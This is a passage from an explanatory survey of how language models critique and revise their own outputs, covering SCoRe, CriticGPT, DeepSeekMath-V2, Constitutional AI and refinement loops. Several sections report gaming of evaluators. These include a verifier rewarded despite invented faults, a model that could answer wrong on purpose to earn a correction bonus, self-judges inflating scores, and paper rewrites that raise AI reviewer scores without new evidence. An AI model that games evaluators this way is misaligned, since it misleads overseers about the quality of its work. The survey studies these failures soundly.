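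A different model can also be too harsh. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because the key contained some of the same wrong answers. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong. A critic that reasoned about the answers might do better, but a weak critic may well reject some of a stronger generator's best work.

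### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can signal a possible error without writing a critique. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the critic read an answer and measure how unlikely it finds each piece of text. If the answer has $T$ pieces, and the critic gives piece $t$ the probability $p_v(y_t)$ after reading the question and everything before it, the measure is

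$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t)\right)$$

In one example, Llama 3 states confidently that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 assigns "1942" a low probability, so the measure is high and the answer is marked as suspect. The measure can therefore catch errors that the generator makes with high confidence.

Gorbett and Jana scored each signal by how often it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the critic's surprise averaged 0.73 and the generator's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. A bigger gap in accuracy between critic and generator didn't improve the signal. Some of the best results came from models of the same size but different families, which they take as evidence that diversity matters more than ability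 here.

But models of the same size can differ in ability. In the most successful of the highlighted pairs, the generator was right 56% of the time and the critic 72%. No pair had a critic less accurate than its generator, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the critic must be at least as accurate.

On trivia questions, better-informed critics did give clearer signals. When one generator and critic had almost equal accuracy, the critic's signal scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the generator's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana think disagreement is uninformative when both models have the same gaps in their knowledge.

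When asked directly whether an answer was right, the critic did little better than chance on MMLU and trivia, and reached only 0.60 on school arithmetic. It had to reply without first working through the problem. The probabilities it assigned to the answer's text were often more informative than its verdict.

For arithmetic, the best and simplest signal was whether the second model got the same answer when it solved the problem itself. This scored 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the critic's surprise and 0.73 for how much ten answers from the generator varied. One attempt by another model was more informative than ten by the same model. But the second models in this comparison were all over five percentage points more accurate than the generators, so some of the advantage again comes from ability. Writing a new solution also takes much more compute than reading an existing one.

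### When the models confer

Disagreement may disappear once models see one another's answers. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026) examines what happens when a model answers a multiple-choice question, learns that several peers chose something else, and answers again. The model saw only the peers' choices and sometimes their confidence, with no arguments.

Revising an answer helps only if the answer was wrong and does harm if it was right, so a system that blocks only harmful revisions has to know whether the first answer was right. Self-critique requires the same judgement. Hu tested several signals of whether the first answer was right, including models' stated confidence and their internal activity. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families, where 0.5 is chance. Changing the models' internal activity to make them trust themselves more reduced helpful revisions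 as well as harmful ones.

A group's final accuracy depended largely on its members' initial answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right finished with 71% to 100% accuracy, while those that began mostly wrong finished with 0% to 32%, often in confident agreement. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 didn't help. Groups of different models were right 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 71% to 77% for their best member.

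Some of these failures would have happened without discussion, because a majority vote is also wrong when most of the group starts with the same wrong answer. The experiments were small, used mostly models from the same family, and gave the models no reasons to weigh, so they are a poor guide to groups that exchange detailed critiques.

Apparent agreement can mislead a model. A panel that unanimously chose a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel. A system that uses several models should therefore record each model's answer before sharing any of the answers among them, because disagreement at that point may be the only sign of an error.

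## Models trained to check themselves

Changing the session or the model can produce a more informative critic, and so can training the critic on answers that someone has already graded.

A model might be trained to judge solutions to thousands of word problems, with a program using the answer key after each verdict to adjust the model so that correct verdicts become more likely. If many of the wrong solutions deduct a discount twice, as GPT-3.5 did with Christina's gift bags, the model learns to check whether a stated rate already includes the discount. When it later reads a new draft, it has no answer key, so this still counts as intrinsic self-correction. But its verdict depends on thousands of earlier comparisons with the answer key, which stored some outside selection in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

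A trained critic may have learned to judge from labels that the generator never used. That is one answer to Huang, Chen and colleagues, who asked why a model that can correct its answer got it wrong at first.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) tests how far such a critic can replace the outside signal. Its critic predicts whether an idea for a machine-learning task will improve the results. The researchers froze the critic and trained another model to propose ideas, using the critic's majority verdict as the only reward, without running experiments to check the verdict. The verdicts still provided a useful training signal, most clearly on a graph-generation task.

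A trained critic is reliable only where its training carries over to the new task. *ExecuCritic* (2026) uses test results to train a code critic, so every training problem needs tests that a computer can run. According to the paper, tidying working code or writing documentation would need some substitute for those tests.

Even within one kind of task, performance can vary widely. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic that judges attempts by coding agents, which are language models that edit software. It learned mostly from test results. These are its results on three parts of its test set:

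| Attempts judged | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Accuracy of all attempts | Accuracy of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,846 | 67% | 48% | 67.8% | 74.7% |
| 11,872 | 79% | 23% | 65.5% | 86.7% |
| 25,727 | 92% | 39% | 66.1% | 82.1% |

Verifier gain is about 7 points on the first part, 21 on the second and 16 on the third. On the first part, the critic's verdicts were correct 62% of the time, less often than if it had accepted everything. Testing it only on the second part would suggest three times the benefit it delivers on the first.

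### SCoRe: training the second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, an influential early method from Google DeepMind that is now mainly of historical interest. SCoRe trains a model to revise its own answers. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction to correct any errors, and answers again without writing a separate critique. During training, a program compares both answers with the known correct answer, but the model gets no such help in tests.

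In one example, the model must find the remainder when (*n*+2)(*n*+4)(*n*+6) is divided by 7, given that *n* itself leaves a remainder of 2. Its first attempt multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. Its second attempt replaces the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder, gets a product of 24, and correctly answers 3.

The researchers first tried supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. They collected pairs of Gemini 1.5 Flash's attempts at MATH problems. One version used only pairs in which the second attempt corrected a wrong first answer. Another matched the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They then added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table shows results on 500 test problems, and the last two columns are percentages of all problems.

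| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections, plus right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Matched wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Matched answers, plus right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
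| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

After training on successful corrections alone, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding pairs in which both answers were right reduced these errors, but the model also corrected fewer wrong answers. In one version, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. First, the model practises on a fixed set of old mistakes, but training changes which mistakes it makes. As training went on, it corrected more of the old first answers and fewer of its own new ones. Second, the model can learn to give its best answer at once and then repeat it with few or no changes.

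In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for right ones. This solves the first problem because the model practises on its current mistakes. It doesn't solve the second, because on the training problems a model that answers correctly at first and then repeats that answer gets the same reward for its final answer as one that corrects an error.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. Improving the first answer is then no longer an easy way to earn more. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

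$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1. If $\alpha$ is 2, the bonus is 2 for correcting a wrong answer, −2 for spoiling a right one, and 0 for leaving an answer unchanged.

The model could learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. With $\alpha$ at 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, while two right answers earn only 2. The results show no sign of this, since 60.0% of first answers were right with or without the bonus.

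SCoRe's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. Out of 500 problems, it corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right ones to wrong. The paper's main figure of 15.6 points is larger because it compares this gain with the untrained model's loss of 11.2 points, so most of it comes from no longer making answers worse. A model that the researchers trained in the ordinary way, to give a single good answer, scored 61.8% on its first try, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score on its second.

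The method outperformed plain majority voting when both generated 32 answers per problem. A majority vote over 32 sampled answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers, revising each once and then voting improved it by 10.5.

The correction rate was 14.5% and the damage rate 2.3%. If these rates stayed constant, revision would stop helping at about 86% accuracy, a level that many newer models exceed on these problems.

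The programming results show that a model can learn to correct another model's programs without learning to correct its own. A model trained on pairs of incorrect and correct programs scored 59.8% at repairing programs by another model, PaLM 2, compared with 60.6% for SCoRe. But when the two models revised their own programs on HumanEval, the first model's score fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

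### CriticGPT and invented bugs

SCoRe needs problems with known answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wanted a method for tasks without known answers. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to write critiques of computer code, and paid people to insert errors into the code so that some errors would be known.

To train CriticGPT, researchers asked contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Knowing the bug's location made the contractors'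 ratings more consistent, and critics trained without inserted bugs performed worse.

In one example, a function must open only files inside a certain directory. The code checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's name, and CriticGPT identifies the flaw, which is that a file in a similarly named directory would also pass.

The researchers compared the critics with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The second figure may be lower partly because the researchers used only natural bugs that a person had already found.

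CriticGPT's weakness was false alarms. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus favoured thoroughness over accuracy. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training other models.

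CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but still many more than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques, often by deleting comments, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. Human judgement therefore still added selection that the trained critic lacked.

The training carried over to some extent beyond code. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and its critiques may have swayed the second raters. About three-quarters of its objections didn't reveal a serious problem.

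### A proof checker and a check on its complaints

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete system that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built for mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and even when a problem has one, a correct number doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

They began with 17,503 competition problems. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and give it a grade. If the experts' grade was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, it earned

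$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier can earn full marks under this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if the faults it lists don't exist. Similarly, GPT-3.5 correctly labeled the gift-bag draft wrong but gave a false reason.

To close the loophole, experts also graded the verifier's reports. The researchers used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the verifier's grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in grading accuracy. However, the meta-verifier provided scores for both the training reward and the quality measurement, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

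The generator needed training in judgement too. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded it for both the proof and the assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

The generator earns a reward only if its output is in the right format. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment reports the flaw and describes it correctly, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. The generator scores highest by finding and fixing faults before it submits the proof, but if it can't fix them, it still scores higher by reporting them.

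In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled new proofs without human graders. If repeated checks found no genuine fault, the system labelled the proof correct, so a proof with an error that the verifier always missed would have been used in training as an example of a good proof. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. That makes this less worrying for competition problems but doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

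One study tested revision on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, a proof-generating model started 32 separate proofs. It revised each one up to seven times, stopping early if it gave the proof full marks. Average scores rose substantially as the limit increased from no revisions to seven. The proofs the model rated highest also scored well above average, so its self-assessments helped identify better proofs.

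The scores in this test came from the system's own verifier, which was also used to train the generator. The rise in scores is therefore only indirect evidence that revision corrected errors. The test also did not compare revision with eight fresh attempts.

Human experts graded the results of a much larger search. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof, and ran for up to 16 rounds. In each round, the model paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight reports and wrote a new proof from every pair, for a total of 512 new proofs per round. The experts found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, and gave the model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90.

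Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. This is strong evidence that a trained critic can tell good proofs from bad ones without an answer key, at least on problems like those in its training. It doesn't show how much of the success came from revising proofs rather than choosing among thousands of them.

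### Learning to judge and learning to solve

DeepSeek trained its critic explicitly, but most reasoning models learn mainly from whether their answers are right, which might also improve their self-checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both rewards were based on known answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems, and accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

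| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to judge solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did. The largest model needed about a quarter as much text to do it. Chen and colleagues think that a model with better judgement notices sooner when its solution is going wrong. Another possibility is that judging a solution often requires working through the problem, so the model practises solving too.

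The paper also concludes that learning to solve problems doesn't improve judgement. That is true of the two smaller models in this test, but the largest model's judgement improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge.

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) found a weaker effect on problem solving. Training only on critiques improved the model's answers, but far less than training on answers did. Training on both gave the best results at both tasks. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large reasoning model, states that even advanced models often struggle to judge their own work without known answers to check it against. The developers added a phase of self-checking whenever training progress stalled, and report that the model then learned faster.

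### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they reply, often including passages where they appear to check their work. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such passages change the answer. The researchers collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers called the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection.

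Over 90% of reflections left the previous answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer made up less than 2% of the total in most cases. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the response and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, and most of those follow an answer that is already right, so it is not a correction rate. If a model's first candidates are right 80% of the time and its final answers are right 83% of the time, it has corrected at least 15% of its wrong first answers, which is similar to SCoRe's correction rate. Reflection does help, but only a little for the amount of text it takes, and some of the gain may come from solving the problem again rather than from finding an error.

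Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on chains of thought cut off after one to six candidate answers. Models trained on chains with six answers were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on chains with one. Only 0.3 points of that gain came from later reflections, and the rest came from more accurate first answers. Training on more examples of successful corrections didn't make the models more likely to correct an error, which fits SCoRe's results with supervised training. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, raising the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflections by 0.3 points or less.

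In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) split each chain of thought into complete solutions and found that later solutions spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones, for five models on two sets of questions. With Qwen3-32B on competition problems, 13.0% of cases went from right to wrong and 7.1% from wrong to right, excluding cases where both solutions were right. This conflicts with the small net gains in *First Try Matters*, perhaps because the two papers divide the text differently.

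Later reflections rarely correct anything, so something other than a detected error may be triggering them. Dang, Li and colleagues propose in *The First Impression Problem* (2025) that the cause is a quick guess the model forms on reading the question. They measured this guess by making models answer 64 times without reasoning. The models wrote at least 21% more when these guesses were further from the reasoned answer. For example, when asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 guesses two, counts three, and then keeps checking its count.

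The researchers tested the idea by deleting the question from the model's input as soon as the model reached its first answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 54% shorter. Accuracy fell by about half a point on two letter-counting tasks. It rose on three harder sets, including three more right answers out of 30 on one competition, even though the model could no longer check whether it had misread the question.

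In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model on false answers to some questions, and it then wrote longer responses to those questions. Training it on correct answers made its responses shorter. A conflict with the model's first guess therefore prompts more checking. But on one set of competition problems, its first guesses were right at most 3% of the time, so a conflict with them was not a useful warning of error.

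### The same faults in an open-ended task

Developers can most easily train a model to check itself on tasks like mathematics. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) instead tested models on a task with more than one right answer. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply trick questions like the well-known one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and could not come from existing versions of the test that includes the bat-and-ball question. The models invented questions in half of the sessions and looked for suitable existing riddles in the other half.

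Three language models judged the results. For each question that failed, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

Most of that rise can be explained without self-critique. The judges decided which questions to replace, so the score couldn't fall. If each replacement had succeeded as often as a first attempt, the share would have reached about 41%. The same calculation gives 31% for the version of the task with invented questions, where the models reached only 28.1%. It gives 49% for the version with existing riddles, where they reached 60.2%, so the feedback probably did help there.

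Of the second attempts that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the first attempt. The rate expected by chance was 74.7%, because some faults were very common. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads, wrote incorrectly that the riddle wasn't in the test, and chose it again on the second attempt.

Trying again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and the third kind, explanations, worked somewhat better. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others, which suggests that whatever they learned about checking in training didn't carry over to this task. The evidence is limited because the judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with human reviewers' verdicts.

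### Checking before the first answer

*First Try Matters* counts only what happens after a model states a candidate answer. If a model corrected a mistake partway through a calculation and then gave the right answer, it would count as having been right the first time. Reasoning training might therefore have considerably improved self-correction before the candidate answer, where this method can't detect it.

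Several findings support this reply. Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted prompts signalling an earlier error into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. During its first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions it did so only about 5% of the time, and mostly changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. The errors all came from the first fifth of the reasoning, so the greater distance between error and prompt may explain part of the decline. The prompts also revealed that there was an error, and noticing an error is often harder than fixing it, as the effect of adding "Wait" suggests.

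*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) includes a small test that gives no such warning about where to look. Researchers inserted one error into each chain of arithmetic and asked a 4-billion-parameter model to name the first wrong step. It found the exact step in a fair number of cases, though the test didn't include natural errors.

Chen and colleagues found that practice at judging improved the answers models gave without separate revision. But first answers can improve without better checking. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning chains with many reflections exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which would help it choose a good method from the start.

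A direct test would remove the checks a model makes before its first answer, change nothing else, and measure how many more errors appear in that answer. If errors rose sharply, that would mean the checks correct errors, which would support Lu and colleagues' explanation for the smaller gains from self-checking after reasoning training.

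## Critique loops in use: model training, research and proofs

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with known answers, but developers often want to use critique loops on tasks that have no answer key, such as making a reply less harmful, improving an essay, planning a study or writing a proof. In these cases, the critic's approval may be the only sign that a revision helped.

### Revising replies according to a written principle

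An early example is the training method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When the same model is then asked to identify ways its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When asked to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises the user not to hack the wifi.

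Each pair of instructions expresses one of 16 principles, which are part of what the researchers call a constitution. The model revised each reply four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained another model on the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones. They used the loop to produce training data so that the finished assistant could answer directly.

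Bai and colleagues also tested whether the written critique was necessary, using a second version in which the model rewrote the reply without one. A preference model, trained on people's judgements of which of two replies was less harmful, scored both kinds of revision. With small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher. With large models, they also scored higher, but only slightly.

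In samples from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the researchers found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first replies. The instruction to rewrite already told the model to remove harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content, so a capable model could follow it without a critique. Most of the large models' improvement therefore came from a second attempt with a clearer instruction. The model received that instruction both with and without the critique step, so the comparison doesn't show whether a first reply written under the same instruction would have been as good. The researchers kept the critiques in their main method because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms.

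The preference scores for harmlessness rose with each of the four revisions, while those for helpfulness fell. Measuring only harmlessness would have missed this decline. The researchers warn that the preference model is less reliable at high scores.

### Is a principle an outside signal?

A reply that breaks a principle is wrong only relative to that principle and some reading of it, whereas an arithmetic error is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. For example, people may disagree about whether a blunt warning is unethical, and a principle that forbids "toxic" content doesn't settle the matter.

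People wrote the principle, so it gives the model outside information about what they want, which the model might otherwise lack. But the model itself judges whether a particular reply breaks the principle, so that judgement is not an outside signal. The problem about Christina's gift bags also came from a person, and it stated that she needs 0.75 bags per invited guest. GPT-3.5 misread that sentence both when it wrote its answer and when it criticised the answer.

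The preference model that scored the revisions brought some human judgement into the experiment, so the comparison of revisions is better evidence than the model's rating of its own work would have been. Later in the training, however, a model replaced humans in judging harm. It chose the less harmful of two replies according to a principle, and its choices trained a new preference model, which then rewarded the assistant. When this training went on too long, the reward no longer matched what the researchers wanted, and assistants became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts.

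### When the critic also keeps the score

Similar problems can occur without training if a loop uses the critic's score to decide which revisions to keep. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in six older models, including GPT-4 and Google's first Gemini. In the main task, the models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model criticised and revised its own translation up to ten times, and the loop accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score.

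A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score $\hat\theta_i$ and the true score $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)$$

A positive value means the model overrates its own work. To check the automatic scores used in most of the study, a graduate student graded 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds. The bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations.

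One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human marker scored this at −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated", and gave the translation a perfect score. The translation still described rats that had developed diabetes, and the human score was still −11.

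Some of this growth in bias would occur even if the critic did not prefer its own work. Suppose a model writes 32 translations that all deserve −10, and a critic gives each a random score between −15 and −5. The critic is right on average, but the highest-scoring translation will get about −5.3, which is nearly five points too high. Choosing by a noisy score favours outputs that the critic happens to overrate, and so does accepting a revision only if it scores higher.

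Xu and colleagues observed this effect when they had three smaller models choose the best of several fresh translations, with no revision. For LLaMA2-7B, selection raised the bias of the chosen translation from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Noise can't explain the 8.8 points, because with one candidate there is nothing to choose between. The models were already overrating their translations before any selection.

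The revisions made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, but no more accurate, according to an automatic measure. A person who doesn't read Yoruba would probably think the later drafts were better.

The models could also make real corrections when the feedback was accurate. In another version of the experiment, a separate program compared each translation with a reference translation and reported the location, type and severity of the errors, but not how to correct them. GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 all improved over five rounds, and GPT-4 changed the rats in its translation to "4-month-old mice". This feedback required a reference translation, so it wouldn't be available for a new sentence, but the improvement shows that inaccurate critiques had been the main obstacle.

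### Essays that only the judge admired

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar divergence in a task where quality is more a matter of taste. They had a model edit 23 human-written college application essays five times each. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. The judge gave advice and a score from 1 to 10 based on set criteria. Three people also scored each essay using the same criteria, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series of edits.

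With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores were much lower and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The researchers also had another copy of the judge score the essays one at a time, without the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore depended on the judge's part in the loop, not just on using a model as a judge.

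The amount of shared history also mattered. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, GPT-3.5's scores diverged clearly from the human ones, and more so with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think a shared context leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. Alternatively, a judge that can see its earlier advice may score an essay higher for following it, whether or not the essay improved.

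A fresh session looks more useful here than in Song's experiment, where a new session found about as many planted errors as the original one. But Song's critic looked for errors in a finished document, whereas this judge had to decide whether a text had improved after being revised on the judge's own advice. A fresh session may do more to prevent inflated scores than to reveal missed errors.

### Better reviews for the same research

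Newer models can also reward a change of wording as if it were a change of substance. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on AI reviewers of scientific papers, using more than 500 recent preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. A revising system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and related work, and rephrase the methods and the analysis of results, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

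The system read several AI reviews of a paper, chose from more than 20 ways to change its presentation, and requested new reviews. It kept the revision if the reviews became more favourable, and repeated this for up to eight rounds. Scores are out of 10:

| AI reviewer | Original score | Score after revision | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
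| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points. Part of it may have come from clearer writing and part from luck, since the system kept whichever version had the best reviews. But polishing sentences and tables helped less than changing how the reviewer understood the paper, for example by repositioning it relative to earlier work.

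One paper had tested its method on only two datasets, and the first review criticised this. The revision described the datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the next review listed that as a strength. The score went from 3 to 6 without a new experiment.

A loop can drift in this direction even when the revising system isn't looking for ways to raise the score, as this one was. For comparison, Yang and colleagues had a simpler agent revise papers repeatedly with no strategy for influencing the reviewer. On a subset of papers, it gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, more than half of what the full system gained on the same papers.

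The reviewers did respond to substance, as scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper's weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments. Attempts to answer criticism also made the reviewer's complaints more severe in 31.6% of rounds. Even so, an AI reviewer's higher score for a revised paper is weak evidence that the research has improved.

### Agents that choose their own research question

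Research agents use this kind of review heavily. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an agent that chooses a question, runs the study on a laptop and writes a paper. Its instructions only suggest looking for societal problems that open data could help with. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, writes 15 to 17 candidate questions and sends the five it ranks highest to a critic, GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't see the agent's scores or ranking.

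Fujimura reports five consecutive runs. The critic made 21 to 26 points in each, 119 in all, and the agent adopted 89 of them fully or in part. The critique did not lead the agent to switch to a different candidate in any run.

The critique did change how the agent tested the question it had chosen. One study was about how to estimate changes in the diversity of Swiss crops. The agent had planned to calibrate its method on a map produced by a classifier and then check the results against the same map. The critic pointed out that the map's errors would affect both steps, and the agent switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew. In another study, the agent tested whether data derived from satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. After the critique, it compared these data with a strong baseline that used only public data on terrain, surface water and drainage.

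This looks like directed revision without selection, in the terms used for generate-and-revise loops. The crop critique identified a specific fault in the plan, and the new plan removed it. Another plan written without the critique might have kept the fault.

However, the rules partly caused the absence of selection. They required the agent to choose the candidate with the highest total of its own scores for qualities such as impact and novelty. The agent could revise those scores after reading the critique, but it could not accept or reject a candidate because of the critic's ranking. The runs therefore don't show whether the critic could have picked a better question.

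They also don't show how much the critique improved the papers, because Fujimura ran no version without it. The adoption rate doesn't measure that improvement either, since the agent decided for itself which points were sound, and AI reviewers make serious complaints that the evidence doesn't support.

Once the first draft was ready, Claude Opus 5.5, a reviewer from another model family, reran the study from its saved records. In the wetland study, the agent had planned a control that shuffled the satellite data. The shuffled data changed the result about as much as the real data did, but the draft's abstract still presented the change as a finding. The reviewer caught this, and the agent rewrote the conclusion to say that the study had not established any benefit from the satellite data.

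That corrected a real error, and the evidence for the correction came from a computation. Rerunning the agent's own code can reveal a claim that doesn't match the results, but it will reproduce any mistake in the reference data.

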